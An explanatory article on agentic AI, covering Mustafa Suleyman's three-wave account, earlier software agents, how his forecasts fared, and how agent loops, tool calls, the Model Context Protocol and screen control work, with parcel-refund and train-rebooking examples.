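# Agentic AI: Suleyman's Three Waves and the Safety of Software That Acts

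## What are the three waves in Suleyman's account of AI?

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a shop's refund system or a programmer's code editor. A chatbot that only answers questions is not agentic. In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman gave an early description of the idea, which he called interactive AI, and presented it as the third of three waves in AI's development.

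Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. In 2023 he headed Inflection AI, a start-up that released a chatbot called Pi that May. He joined Microsoft in 2024 and now heads its AI division, Microsoft AI.

Suleyman described the three waves in an interview with Will Douglas Heaven, which MIT Technology Review published on 15 September 2023. The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by 'interactive AI'* quotes the passage at length. Suleyman said the first wave was classification, in which deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, showed that computers could learn to classify images, video, audio and language. The second wave, under way at the time, was generative, with systems that took in the same kinds of data and produced new data. The third would be "the interactive phase", in which people would give an AI a task and it would carry it out.

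Some reports credited Suleyman with Heaven's definition of interactive AI as bots that do tasks by "calling on other software and other people to get stuff done". The phrase comes from Heaven's introduction, which OODA Loop's *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023) reproduces. Three days after the interview, Business Insider's *The next phase in AI is interactive bots that'll carry out tasks* (2023) printed it as a quotation from Suleyman. In his own version, from an extract on the Genetic Literacy Project's website, the user gives the system "a general, high-level goal" and the system uses all its tools to act on it, talking to other people and other AIs. Both versions describe AI that carries out tasks, but only Suleyman's mentions AIs talking to other AIs.

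### One email, handled three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to ask for their money back. The parcel was due on Monday, it is now Thursday, and the tracking page has not changed.

A first-wave system is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A model is a very large set of numbers, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The shop's list might contain complaint, question, return, praise and spam. To train the classifier, staff label several thousand old emails by hand, and a training program adjusts the model's numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. For the new email, the model might produce scores of 0.91 for complaint, 0.06 for return and almost nothing for the rest, and the mail software then moves the email to the complaints folder. The label gets the email to the right desk sooner, but the classifier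 doesn't answer the customer.

In the second wave, the model writes the answer. A generative model produces new data, such as pictures, speech or text, that resembles the data it learned from. Text generators are usually language models, which learn to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous amount of writing. Given the email and an instruction to reply, the language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. ChatGPT and Pi worked like this, with extra training for conversation.

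The shop gets a draft, which may include the sentence "We have refunded your £38." The model has only written text, so that sentence is false until an employee opens the payment system and issues the refund.

A third-wave system issues the refund. The shop gives it a goal, to settle this complaint within the refund rules, and the work might then go as follows:

1. The model writes a request for the customer's order. The shop's software runs the request against its database and returns the record, which shows that the courier last scanned the parcel six days ago.
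2. With that record added to its input, the model writes a second request, for a refund of £38. The payment system issues it and returns a confirmation number.
3. The model writes to the courier to ask for a trace on the parcel.
4. It writes to the customer, and this time the sentence about the refund is true.

Each of these requests is a tool call, a structured piece of text that the software around the model carries out. The system is an AI agent, in which a model repeatedly selects an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. Each result can change what the model does next. If the order record had shown that a neighbour signed for the parcel on Wednesday, the model would probably have written to the customer and not used the payment system. A script that refunds every complaint after three days would not make this adjustment unless a programmer had planned for it. The machine-learning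 researcher Gaël Varoquaux also emphasises that agents can adapt their strategy to what the tools return partway through. He adds that they need much more computing because they work through one sub-task after another.

A generative model is still at work inside the agent, and a tool call is itself generated text. So the third wave does not, on this description, require a new kind of model. The essay *AI may pursue goals* makes the point with a recipe: take a good planning tool, tell it to keep coming up with actions that make some goal more likely, and have it execute them. That makes the step from drafting to acting sound easier than it was in 2023, when a model could write a plausible plan and still lose its way on the third item. But it does locate the change correctly, in what happens to the output after the model has produced it. (Whether AI in fact developed in this order is a separate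 matter from what the three terms mean.)

### Conversation, goals and the freedom to act

Suleyman tied the third wave to a change in how people operate computers. He told Heaven he had long bet that conversation would replace clicking buttons and typing as the interface of the future. Conversation fits with the high-level goals. Buttons cover only the operations that a designer foresaw, and the person clicking them supplies the plan. An employee who deals with the late parcel by hand opens the order screen, copies the tracking number into the courier's form, goes to the payments page and enters an amount, and could stop or do something else at each point. The single instruction "Sort out this late parcel" leaves all of those choices to the system.

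An agent can also converse with third parties. The courier may offer no direct connection for the shop's agent, but it will have an email address that a person answers, or a chatbot of its own. In the same month as the MIT Technology Review interview, in a conversation with Rob Wiblin published as 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman said he would ask whether such a machine can use APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another), how persuasive it is with humans, and whether it can get other AIs to do things. Persuasion is harmless in the parcel case, where the agent talks a reluctant courier into starting a trace, but it is easy to think of harmful uses.

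The word "interactive" was somewhat confusing. DW's *Interactive AI to break onto the scene in 2024* (2023) describes interactive AI partly as deeper, more human-like conversation, and gives Character.ai, a site where people chat with invented personalities, as an early example. If tools and goals define the third wave, such a chatbot belongs to the second, because it only produces text for the user to read. The current term, "agentic", is clearer in that it emphasizes action.

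Suleyman's boldest contrast was about technology in general. "Technology today is static," he said in the passage The Independent quotes, meaning that it does roughly what people tell it to do. He said it was about to become "animated", with "the potential freedom, if you give it, to take actions", and called this a step change in the history of our species. This overstates how new the change is, since thermostats and automatic trading programs have long acted without anyone pressing a button at the time. But their makers decided in advance what they would do in each case, whereas a model generates the parcel agent's steps as it runs, in response to what the order record contains.

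The words "if you give it" imply that freedom to act is something a person grants, separate from what the system is able to do. The shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to £50 without approval and require an employee to approve anything larger, even though the same model handles both.

A month earlier, Schneier on Security's *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (2023) had described a similar system, a language model with access to a person's past conversations, a calorie calculator, restaurant menus and a digital wallet. It could infer that the person wants to lose weight, find the nearest restaurant with a suitable low-calorie pizza and order it. With data from a smartwatch, it might detect low blood sugar and order before the person felt hungry. This system would act without being given a goal, whereas in Suleyman's version the user states one.

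Suleyman was also describing his own company's plans. He told Heaven that Inflection was going to develop Pi into interactive AI. Pi was not interactive in this sense at the time, and Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, had introduced it to Fortune readers as a chatbot that listened well and did little else. When Suleyman forecast that generative AI was a passing phase, he had a generative product on the market and an interest in what would follow it, so it seems fair to discount his grander phrases a little.

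In July, Suleyman (2023) described what he had in mind more exactly in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. He distinguished what an AI can say or generate from what it can achieve in the world, and proposed a test of the second. Someone gives the system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought that something like this could be as little as two years away, but that systems still needed reliable memory, accurate and current databases, and what developers call hierarchical planning, which means splitting a goal into subgoals and joining the pieces into one process.

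That autumn, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not working on autonomy. This mostly fits his account of interactive AI, because by "autonomy" he meant systems that form their own goals and make decisions without human oversight, whereas an interactive AI gets its goal from the user. A parcel agent would be autonomous in this sense if it decided, unprompted, that the shop needed a new courier and began negotiating with one. The distinction is less clear than he made it sound, however. A system given a high-level goal has to produce its own subgoals, which is the purpose of hierarchical planning, and the vaguer the instruction, the more of the goal the system supplies.

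### Why action raises different safety questions

The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and treats AI systems that have this capacity as a source of distinctive risks.

If the classifier labels the complaint as praise, the email sits in the wrong folder until someone reads it, and the customer waits a few more days. If the language model drafts a reply offering a refund the customer has no right to, an employee can delete the offer before sending the reply. In both cases, a person has a chance to notice the error before it does most of its harm. But if the agent matches the email to the wrong order and refunds £900 for a laptop that arrived safely last month, the money is gone by the time anyone looks. The error can also lead to others, because the record of the refund is now part of the model's input.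 The agent may next ask the courier to trace a laptop the customer already has.

There are exceptions on both sides. If the shop sets its mail server to delete everything the classifier labels "spam", a wrong label does damage before anyone can catch it. Words alone can also hurt the person who reads them. And some actions are fairly easy to reverse. The shop may be able to recover the £900, though it cannot unsend the message to the courier. Still, an employee no longer reads a draft before anything happens, so the shop has to limit what the agent may do, require approval before certain steps, or accept that it will be repairing some mistakes afterwards.

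An off switch offers only limited protection. The Independent's article recalls that colleagues of Suleyman's at DeepMind had helped to develop a "big red button" for AI in the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which describes how a human operator could shut down or override a misbehaving robot to avoid irreversible consequences. The idea makes sense only for a system that acts, unlike a mail classifier, but it depends on the operator noticing the problem in time, and a refund can go through in about a second.

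Suleyman replied to Heaven that people should set boundaries the technology cannot cross. According to CXOToday's *GenAI a Phase*, he wanted them at every level, from the code, to how a system deals with humans and other AIs, to the incentives of the companies that build it. His example of a forbidden activity was an AI updating its own code without human oversight, which he thought governments might license as they license the handling of nuclear material. In the July essay, he had been more cautious about agents themselves. He wrote that having them complete tasks "out in the wild" was fraught with problems, and he expected that a conversation, and likely a pause, would be needed before anyone put a system like the million-dollar trader into operation.

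After moving to Microsoft, Suleyman told Reid Hoffman, his co-founder at Inflection, that risk would clearly rise if models could take actions on web pages and use APIs completely independently of human oversight (Masters of Scale, *Is AI a new species?*). The interactive AI he had forecast in 2023 would routinely use web pages and APIs too, so he distinguishes the product from the hazard only by whether humans oversee it.

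## Has AI developed as the three-wave account says?

Suleyman's account works better as a forecast of what companies would sell than as a history of the field. Companies have released AI products in roughly the order he gave, but researchers built programs that act decades before programs that write fluent text. The third wave also has not replaced the second, since today's agents run on generative models.

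### Software agents before ChatGPT

Researchers were building software agents by the early 1990s. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, described several in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), including one that handled email. It watched what its user did with each message. When a new message arrived, it compared it with similar ones in its memory to predict what the user would do, and gave the prediction a confidence level. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested the action if its confidence was above the lower threshold, and acted without asking if it was above the higher one. The online shop's £50 limit on refunds works similarly, but depends on the size of the payment rather than the agent's confidence.

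Two years later, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to settle what "agent" meant. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition, because it runs once and its output does not normally change its next input. A thermostat does, which Franklin and Graesser accepted. The agent that handled the late parcel would too, because the refund it issues becomes part of what it reads next.

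Suleyman's own company, DeepMind, built AlphaGo, one of the best-known agents of the following decades. In March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT's release, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used deep neural networks, so a defender of the three-wave account can't dismiss it as an older kind of AI.

Machines were also acting outside games. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless cars across 150 miles of desert in 2004, and no car got further than eight miles. The cars' vision systems could not distinguish shadows from rocks. Five cars finished the next year. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), John Launchbury, then a director at DARPA, credits the change to machine learning. He also describes a ship that could spend a couple of months at sea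 without anyone directing it.

Suleyman knew about AlphaGo, so he presumably meant something narrower, such as when each ability reached ordinary users in a general form. In that sense, his order mostly holds. AlphaGo could only place a stone on one of 361 points, and Maes's agent could only do things like file, delete or forward mail. The new thing in 2023 was that a language model could write a request to any program that accepts text, so the same model could refund a parcel and edit code.

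### Agents are generative models in a loop

The parcel agent still uses a generative model, and without the software that carries out the model's requests, it would be a chatbot. The word "wave" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that one kind of AI replaces another. Suleyman encouraged this reading when he told MIT Technology Review that generative AI was just a phase.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, describes the relationship in much the same way. Its *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) attributes agentic AI to foundation models (large general-purpose models), longer inputs, better prompting, retrieving relevant documents, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. These are ways of training a generative model or giving it input.

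As a result, agents inherit the faults of generative models. A model that sometimes invents a court case in a draft can also invent an order number when it calls a tool to issue a refund. If that number belongs to a real order, the refund goes to the wrong customer.

Agents also draw on the older research. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself and adjusting its networks towards moves that won, a method known as reinforcement learning. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described a similar method for language models in March 2025. According to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, developers take problems whose answers they can check, let the model attempt each one hundreds of times, and reward it as it does better. So the two lines of work have merged, which a sequence of waves does not show.

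### What happened after September 2023

Part of Suleyman's forecast described things that already existed. In March 2023 OpenAI had announced plugins, which let ChatGPT send requests to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. A week later the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to break a goal into steps and work through them one after another. It attracted a great deal of attention but often got stuck in loops. Suleyman was therefore predicting that crude tools would become good and common. That is easier than predicting something with no precedent, though many people who watched Auto-GPT fail would have doubted it.

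The main events since then are these:

- **March 2024:** Suleyman moves to Microsoft, where he takes charge of consumer products including its assistant Copilot, as Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* recounts. Most of Inflection's staff go with him.
- **October 2024:** Anthropic releases a test version of "computer use", in which its model Claude looks at pictures of a screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types.
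- **January 2025:** OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to its highest-paying US subscribers.
- **April 2025:** Microsoft announces Actions for Copilot, which is meant to book tables and tickets on the web.
- **July 2025:** OpenAI builds Operator's abilities into ChatGPT itself.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI announce agents for businesses that do much of what companies now buy separate software for. Software shares fall sharply, as Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported for Fortune.
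- **November 2026:** Microsoft is bringing agents to Windows 11. Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, set this beside a warning from Suleyman that AI which improves AI is a dangerous capability.

The forecast failed for Pi, the one product Suleyman named. He left Inflection six months after the interview, the company turned to selling AI to businesses, and Pi remained a chatbot. The failure probably had more to do with Inflection's finances than with the idea, since larger companies released what he had described within about a year.

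It is harder to say how many people use agents. Programmers seem to be furthest ahead. In February 2026 Suleyman said that software developers were already using "AI-assisted coding" for the vast majority of their code, but that phrase covers everything from an agent that writes a whole program to a tool that finishes a line. For other work, Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) reports research by Google that put AI use in general occupations at 21% and the full automation of tasks below 10%. Google did not count agents separately, but the second figure is closer to what Suleyman had in mind, because a person who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph is using AI without handing over the task. Businesses may also be behind individuals. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) observed in November that most of the attention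 to agentic AI over the previous year or two had gone to individual use.

The central prediction nevertheless came true. People can now give an AI system a goal in ordinary language, and the system will use other software to pursue it. AIs have also begun to talk to other AIs, as Suleyman expected. In April 2025, Google published a common format for messages between agents. Some programming products let one agent hand parts of a job to others.

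Conversation has not replaced other interfaces. The first computer-using agents worked by clicking the buttons that designers had made for people, which gave companies a reason to keep the buttons. Screens also do some jobs better than talk does. Someone choosing between forty flights can scan a table of prices far more quickly than a chatbot can describe them, and a shop employee who has to approve a large refund only needs to press one button. Microsoft is adding agents to Windows but has kept its graphical interface. DW quotes Suleyman as saying that people would talk to their AI "instead of just clicking on buttons and typing". If "just" means that conversation would join the other methods, he was right, but that is a much smaller claim than calling conversation "the future interface".

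### A business that makes a profit

Suleyman proposed his million-dollar test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million through online retail, as a way to tell when the third wave had arrived. He called it a "modern Turing test" in his book *The Coming Wave*. Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, asks whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, and Fortune (2023) noted that a chatbot can pass it through imitation. Imitation helps less in retail, where a manufacturer has to deliver goods and strangers have to pay for them.

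Money is a noisy measure of ability, though. Among a few hundred traders, one may make a tenfold return by luck, and a capable system might fail because it ordered umbrellas before a dry summer. Evaluators would need many runs, at $100,000 each, to tell skill from luck. They would also have to record how much the human helpers did, since a person who vetoes every bad purchase is making many of the business decisions.

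The best-known real trial came around the end of the two years Suleyman had thought might be enough, and it was far smaller than his test. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, and the business shrank from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, with newer models and better tools, the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Making a small profit on snacks is much easier than making $1 million, but it takes several of the same skills, and the improvement took only months. Suleyman may have been right about the direction, but two years was too soon for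 the full test.

### The forecast about office work

In February 2026 Suleyman made a bolder forecast, telling the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said that most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027, so the forecast is still open.

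The evidence at the time did not point to such rapid change. Angelo cited a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found lawyers and accountants were trying AI on specific tasks, such as reviewing documents, with marginal productivity gains. A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that software developers took about 20% longer with AI than without it. However, METR tested tools from early 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so that result is now weak evidence about the forecast. There was also some evidence of faster change, as the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 to AI.

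Many people took Suleyman to be predicting the end of office jobs. In June he said on The Verge's podcast that he had been talking about tasks, not jobs, and called the distinction very important. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treated this as a reversal. Suleyman did say "tasks" in February, but he also said "fully automated". By June he expected AI to help office workers complete their tasks, according to Mousicos (2026) in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*. The distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't explain this larger retreat, because an accountant whom AI helps with a tax return is still doing the tax return.

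He went further in October, when he promoted an essay by the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of the work in the US economy consists of fairly simple clerical and mental tasks that AI could in principle take over. He expects businesses to find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work. Mynavi News suggests that this need not conflict with the February forecast, because the forecast concerns what AI can do, while Acemoglu's estimate concerns what companies will adopt.

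That seems too generous. In February Suleyman said most of the tasks "will be" automated, not that they could be. In October he added an argument about models' ability. According to Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* (2026), he wrote that "even 99% accuracy isn't enough for full automation" because the last 1% is the hard part. If he is right, models must get through that last 1% by August 2027 to meet the deadline he set in February.

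The gap between ability and use still matters, and others have relied on it more consistently. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, argued in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still expects jobs to change radically. He generally expects gradual change, but allows that it may not be gradual if AI begins to improve itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. Neither claimed that the models had stopped improving. A company can have an agent that can do a task and still take years to hand the task over, because it has to rearrange the work around the agent and decide who checks the results.

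### Other ways of dividing up the history

Suleyman's is one of several schemes of this kind, and they disagree about what makes a new stage.

| Scheme | Stages in order | What separates the stages | Where the parcel agent fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023 | Classification, generative, interactive | What happens to the model's output | Third wave |
| DARPA, 2017 | Handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning, contextual adaptation | How the system gets its knowledge and reasons with it | Mostly second wave |
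| OpenAI, 2024 | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations | How much the system can do | Below or at level 3, depending on how long it can work |
| Huang, 2025 | Perception, generative, agentic, physical | The kind of product | Agentic |

DARPA also divides AI into three waves, but they differ from Suleyman's. In Launchbury's first wave, experts write rules for the computer to follow, as tax specialists did for the program TurboTax. In his second, systems learn patterns from data, so it includes both the classifiers and the generative models of Suleyman's scheme. Launchbury wanted third-wave systems to build models that explain what they perceive. Such a system could identify a cat in a picture and list the features that show it is one, such as ears, paws and fur. It could also learn to recognise a handwritten digit from one or two examples instead of 50,000. DARPA (2018) committed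 more than $2 billion to research programmes with this aim.

Launchbury's scheme has no separate stage for acting. He puts chess programs in the first wave and the self-directing ship in the second, which fits the history better than Suleyman's order does. He also said that the first wave was still relevant and that progress would require combining the first two, so his waves add to one another. His forecast has been less accurate. Language models can now pick up a task from a few examples and give reasons in words, though those reasons may differ from the computation that produced the answer. They gained these abilities through statistical learning on an enormous scale, which he had expected to fall short. His complaint that second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" still applies to agents.

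OpenAI's five levels measure ability rather than describe history. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a document that Bloomberg had published, and adds that the company's leaders told staff in July 2024 that its systems were at level 1 and close to level 2. PYMNTS describes level 3, agents, as systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, which is a rough standard that someone could check. A parcel agent that finishes in two minutes has not been shown to meet it. The order of the levels also matched OpenAI's own releases for a while, since its first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024, four months before Operator. Axios pointed out that none of the levels covers AI that acts on its own initiative. Suleyman's third wave doesn't cover this either.

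Huang's sequence is the closest to Suleyman's, and he presented it more than a year later. In January 2025, he listed perception AI, generative AI and then physical AI, meaning systems such as robots that understand and act in the material world (NVIDIA, 2025). By March he had added agentic AI between generative and physical AI (Newsday, 2025). Like Suleyman's, his order conflicts with the history. He also said in the March speech that Nvidia had been working on self-driving cars for over a decade, so its work on physical AI began well before its generative stage. Both sequences make more sense as guesses about when each technology will become general and sell widely.

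Both men were selling what they forecast. According to OODA Loop, a deal with Nvidia had given Inflection one of the largest stocks of AI hardware in the world by the time Suleyman gave his interview. Huang announced tools for building agents and models for training robots in the same January speech that set out his stages, and in March he told his audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us". A year later, NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) named agents and physical AI among the workloads driving the company's growth.

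As sellers, Suleyman and Huang gain when customers believe that the next stage is close, which is a reason to distrust their dates in particular. Their forecasts may still be right, since both men knew what laboratories were building, and agents did arrive. But their companies helped fund the development of agents, so the existence of these products is weak evidence that the two men understood where the technology was bound to go. Figures on how many people keep using agents, and for what, would be better evidence, because a company can add an agent to Windows even if no one wants it.

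A commercial interest can also favour understatement. Microsoft AI published Acemoglu's essay, with its estimate of 5%, in the first issue of its magazine, and a company that sells assistants to office workers has some reason to tell them that their jobs are safe.

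## How does a language model operate other software?

An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, carries out a model's tool calls. It also gives the model its input and records the results.

### The agent loop

The harness first assembles the model's input, called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt used by Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The prompt contains general instructions, the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the folder it is working in, followed by the user's request. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary English and a list of the arguments it takes. Codex's most important tool, `shell`, runs commands on the computer. Another tool only updates a written plan.

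The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on everything so far. In outline:

```
record = instructions + tool list + user's goal

repeat:
    output = model(record)
    add output to record

    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user
        stop

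    for each tool call in output:
        if the call is malformed or forbidden:
            result = an error message
        else:
            result = run(call)
        add result to record

    if steps, time or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
```

Normally the loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. The harness treats any such message as the end of the turn, even if it is a question or reports a success that never happened. The limit in the last two lines stops the loop if the model never writes such a message, as when Auto-GPT got stuck.

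Long tasks require a lot of computation because the model reads the whole record at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, then after *n* steps the model has read *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a hundred steps leave a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 5 million. Codex avoids most of this computation through caching. When a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, OpenAI's servers reuse the earlier computation, and Bolin says the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which stopped the cache from working.

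Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this pattern for language models in ReAct (2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting". They put a few written examples in the prompt, each repeating a sequence of reasoning, action and result, and the model continued the pattern. It could search Wikipedia, for instance, and use the results to decide what to search for next. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat systems trained specifically for such tasks by 34 percentage points. Developers now train models to write tool calls in a fixed format, so they no longer need to demonstrate the pattern in the prompt.

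### Moving a meeting and rebooking a train

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a user in York tells an assistant, "Move Thursday's contract review with Dana to Friday afternoon, and change my train to match." The meeting is in London, and the harness is connected to the user's calendar and a railway's booking system. The run might go as follows.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
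| 1 | `find_events(person="Dana", date="2026-12-10")` | Event 31: contract review, 14:00 to 15:00, London | Only reads |
| 2 | `find_free_time(people=["me", "Dana"], date="2026-12-11", after="12:00")` | Both free from 14:30 to 16:00 | Only reads |
| 3 | `list_bookings(date="2026-12-10")` | Ticket QX7: York to London, £48, exchange fee £10 | Only reads |
| 4 | `search_trains(from="York", to="London", date="11/12/2026", arrive_by="14:00")` | Error: 12 November 2026 is in the past. Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD. Today is 2026-12-07. | Only reads |
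| 5 | `search_trains(from="York", to="London", date="2026-12-11", arrive_by="14:00")` | Train 1131: leaves 11:31, arrives 13:25, £48 | Only reads |
| 6 | `move_event(id=31, start="2026-12-11T14:30")` | Event moved, new invitation sent to Dana | Changes the calendar, which the agent can change back. It cannot unsend the invitation. |
| 7 | `exchange_ticket(ticket="QX7", train="1131")` | Confirmation needed: £10 fee, QX7 becomes void | Nothing yet |
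| 8 | The same call, with the user's "yes" attached | New ticket QZ2, £10 charged | Cannot be undone |

The model then writes a message without a tool call, giving the new time, the train and the £10 fee, and the loop ends.

In step 4 the model wrote 11 December in the British order, and the booking system read it in the American order. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to applications, the call and its result would look roughly like this:

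```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_trains",
            "arguments": {"from": "York", "to": "London",
                          "date": "11/12/2026",
                          "arrive_by": "14:00"}}}

{"content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "12 November 2026 is in the past. ..."}],
 "isError": true}
```

The model recovers because the harness puts the error message into the record, where the model reads it before writing step 5. Some harnesses used to not pass such messages to the model. A proposal that the Model Context Protocol has since adopted reports that when the coding program Cursor tried to book flights, it typically sent a date in 2024, then sent the same call three times with no information about why it had failed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) now recommends that harnesses pass errors like this one to the model. It treats a call to a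 tool that doesn't exist as a different kind of error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

The user was also lucky that the railway's booking system could detect that the date was wrong. If the trip had been on 2 January, the system would have interpreted "02/01/2027" as 1 February, found trains and reported no error. The agent might then have bought a ticket for the wrong month.

MCP lets a tool's provider label its effects, much like the last column of the table. The labels cover whether the tool only reads, whether it destroys something, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it reaches outside systems. Moving the event to 14:30 is safe to repeat because the calendar ends up the same. Exchanging the ticket twice might cost £20, so if the connection drops during step 8, the harness should look up the booking before it tries again. No label covers whether an action can be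 undone. For example, the invitation to Dana destroys nothing but can't be recalled.

The protocol's maintainers stress in a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026), that the labels are only hints. A dishonest provider can label a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. If a tool has no labels, the protocol defaults to the riskiest value for each one, but the maintainers say that programs vary in how strictly they follow this.

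The order of the steps also matters. The agent sensibly did all its reading first and exchanged the ticket last, so it could still have moved the meeting back if there had been no train. A more careful agent would have waited for Dana to accept the new time before exchanging the ticket. The loop doesn't enforce either precaution, so both depend on what the model writes or on a rule that a developer adds to the harness.

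### Tools, code and the screen

The agent in the example used a programming interface. The railway had defined one request that outside programs could send to search trains and another to exchange tickets. This makes the work quick and the effects fairly clear, but the agent can only make the requests the railway has defined.

An agent can also write and run a program that makes many requests. This helps when there is a lot of data, because when an agent calls tools directly, every result passes through the model. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the example of an agent that copies a sales meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer database. With direct tool calls, the model reads the transcript and writes it out again in the next call, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may make copying mistakes. A short program can move the text directly. In Anthropic's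 example, having the agent write code and load only the tool descriptions it needed reduced the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The same approach can keep customers' email addresses out of the model's input.

The drawback is that one step can now take many actions. A program with a loop might exchange four hundred tickets before the model reads any result. Anthropic acknowledges that running code written by a model requires an isolated environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need to the same degree.

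The third route is through the screen. The harness takes a screenshot, the model writes an action such as `click(412, 630)` or `type("11 December")`, and the harness moves the pointer or presses the keys and takes another screenshot. Finding a Friday train could easily take a dozen steps, including one to close the cookie notice. But this route works with almost any program a person can use, even one that offers no programming interface.

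Screen control is harder to supervise, though. The name `exchange_ticket` shows what the call does, so the harness can hold it until the user approves it. `click(412, 630)` might close an advertisement or buy a first-class seat, and the harness can't determine which from the coordinates.

Many agents now have both a screen and tools, and researchers have compared the two. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added tools to OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer, and found that the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. But the models often didn't use them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites that work as showing that even strong models called tools on only 36.3% of tasks. *ToolCUA* (2026), however, says the measure also gives credit for avoiding tools where clicking is better, so the figure probably isn't a simple count of missed chances to use tools.

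Agents have become much better at using screens since 2025. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in the current version of OSWorld using the screen alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). According to Epoch AI, the successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Steel.dev lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 earned 68% of the available credit but fully completed only 31% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported a new best in computer and browser use for GPT-6 Astra. Tools still save steps and make effects easier to check, but agents can now operate applications that have no programming interface.

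### Shared protocols

Before a common format existed, developers had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an agent and an application. Ten agents and fifty applications could need 500 connections. If they all follow one standard, each agent and each application implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software, in November 2024. A company that runs an application puts an MCP server in front of it, a program that accepts requests in the protocol's format. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its calls, first sends the server a `tools/list` request. It receives the name, description and arguments of each tool and puts them in the prompt. When the model writes a call, the harness sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The company running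 the application doesn't need to know who made the model, and the user can switch to another company's agent without waiting for anyone to build a new connection.

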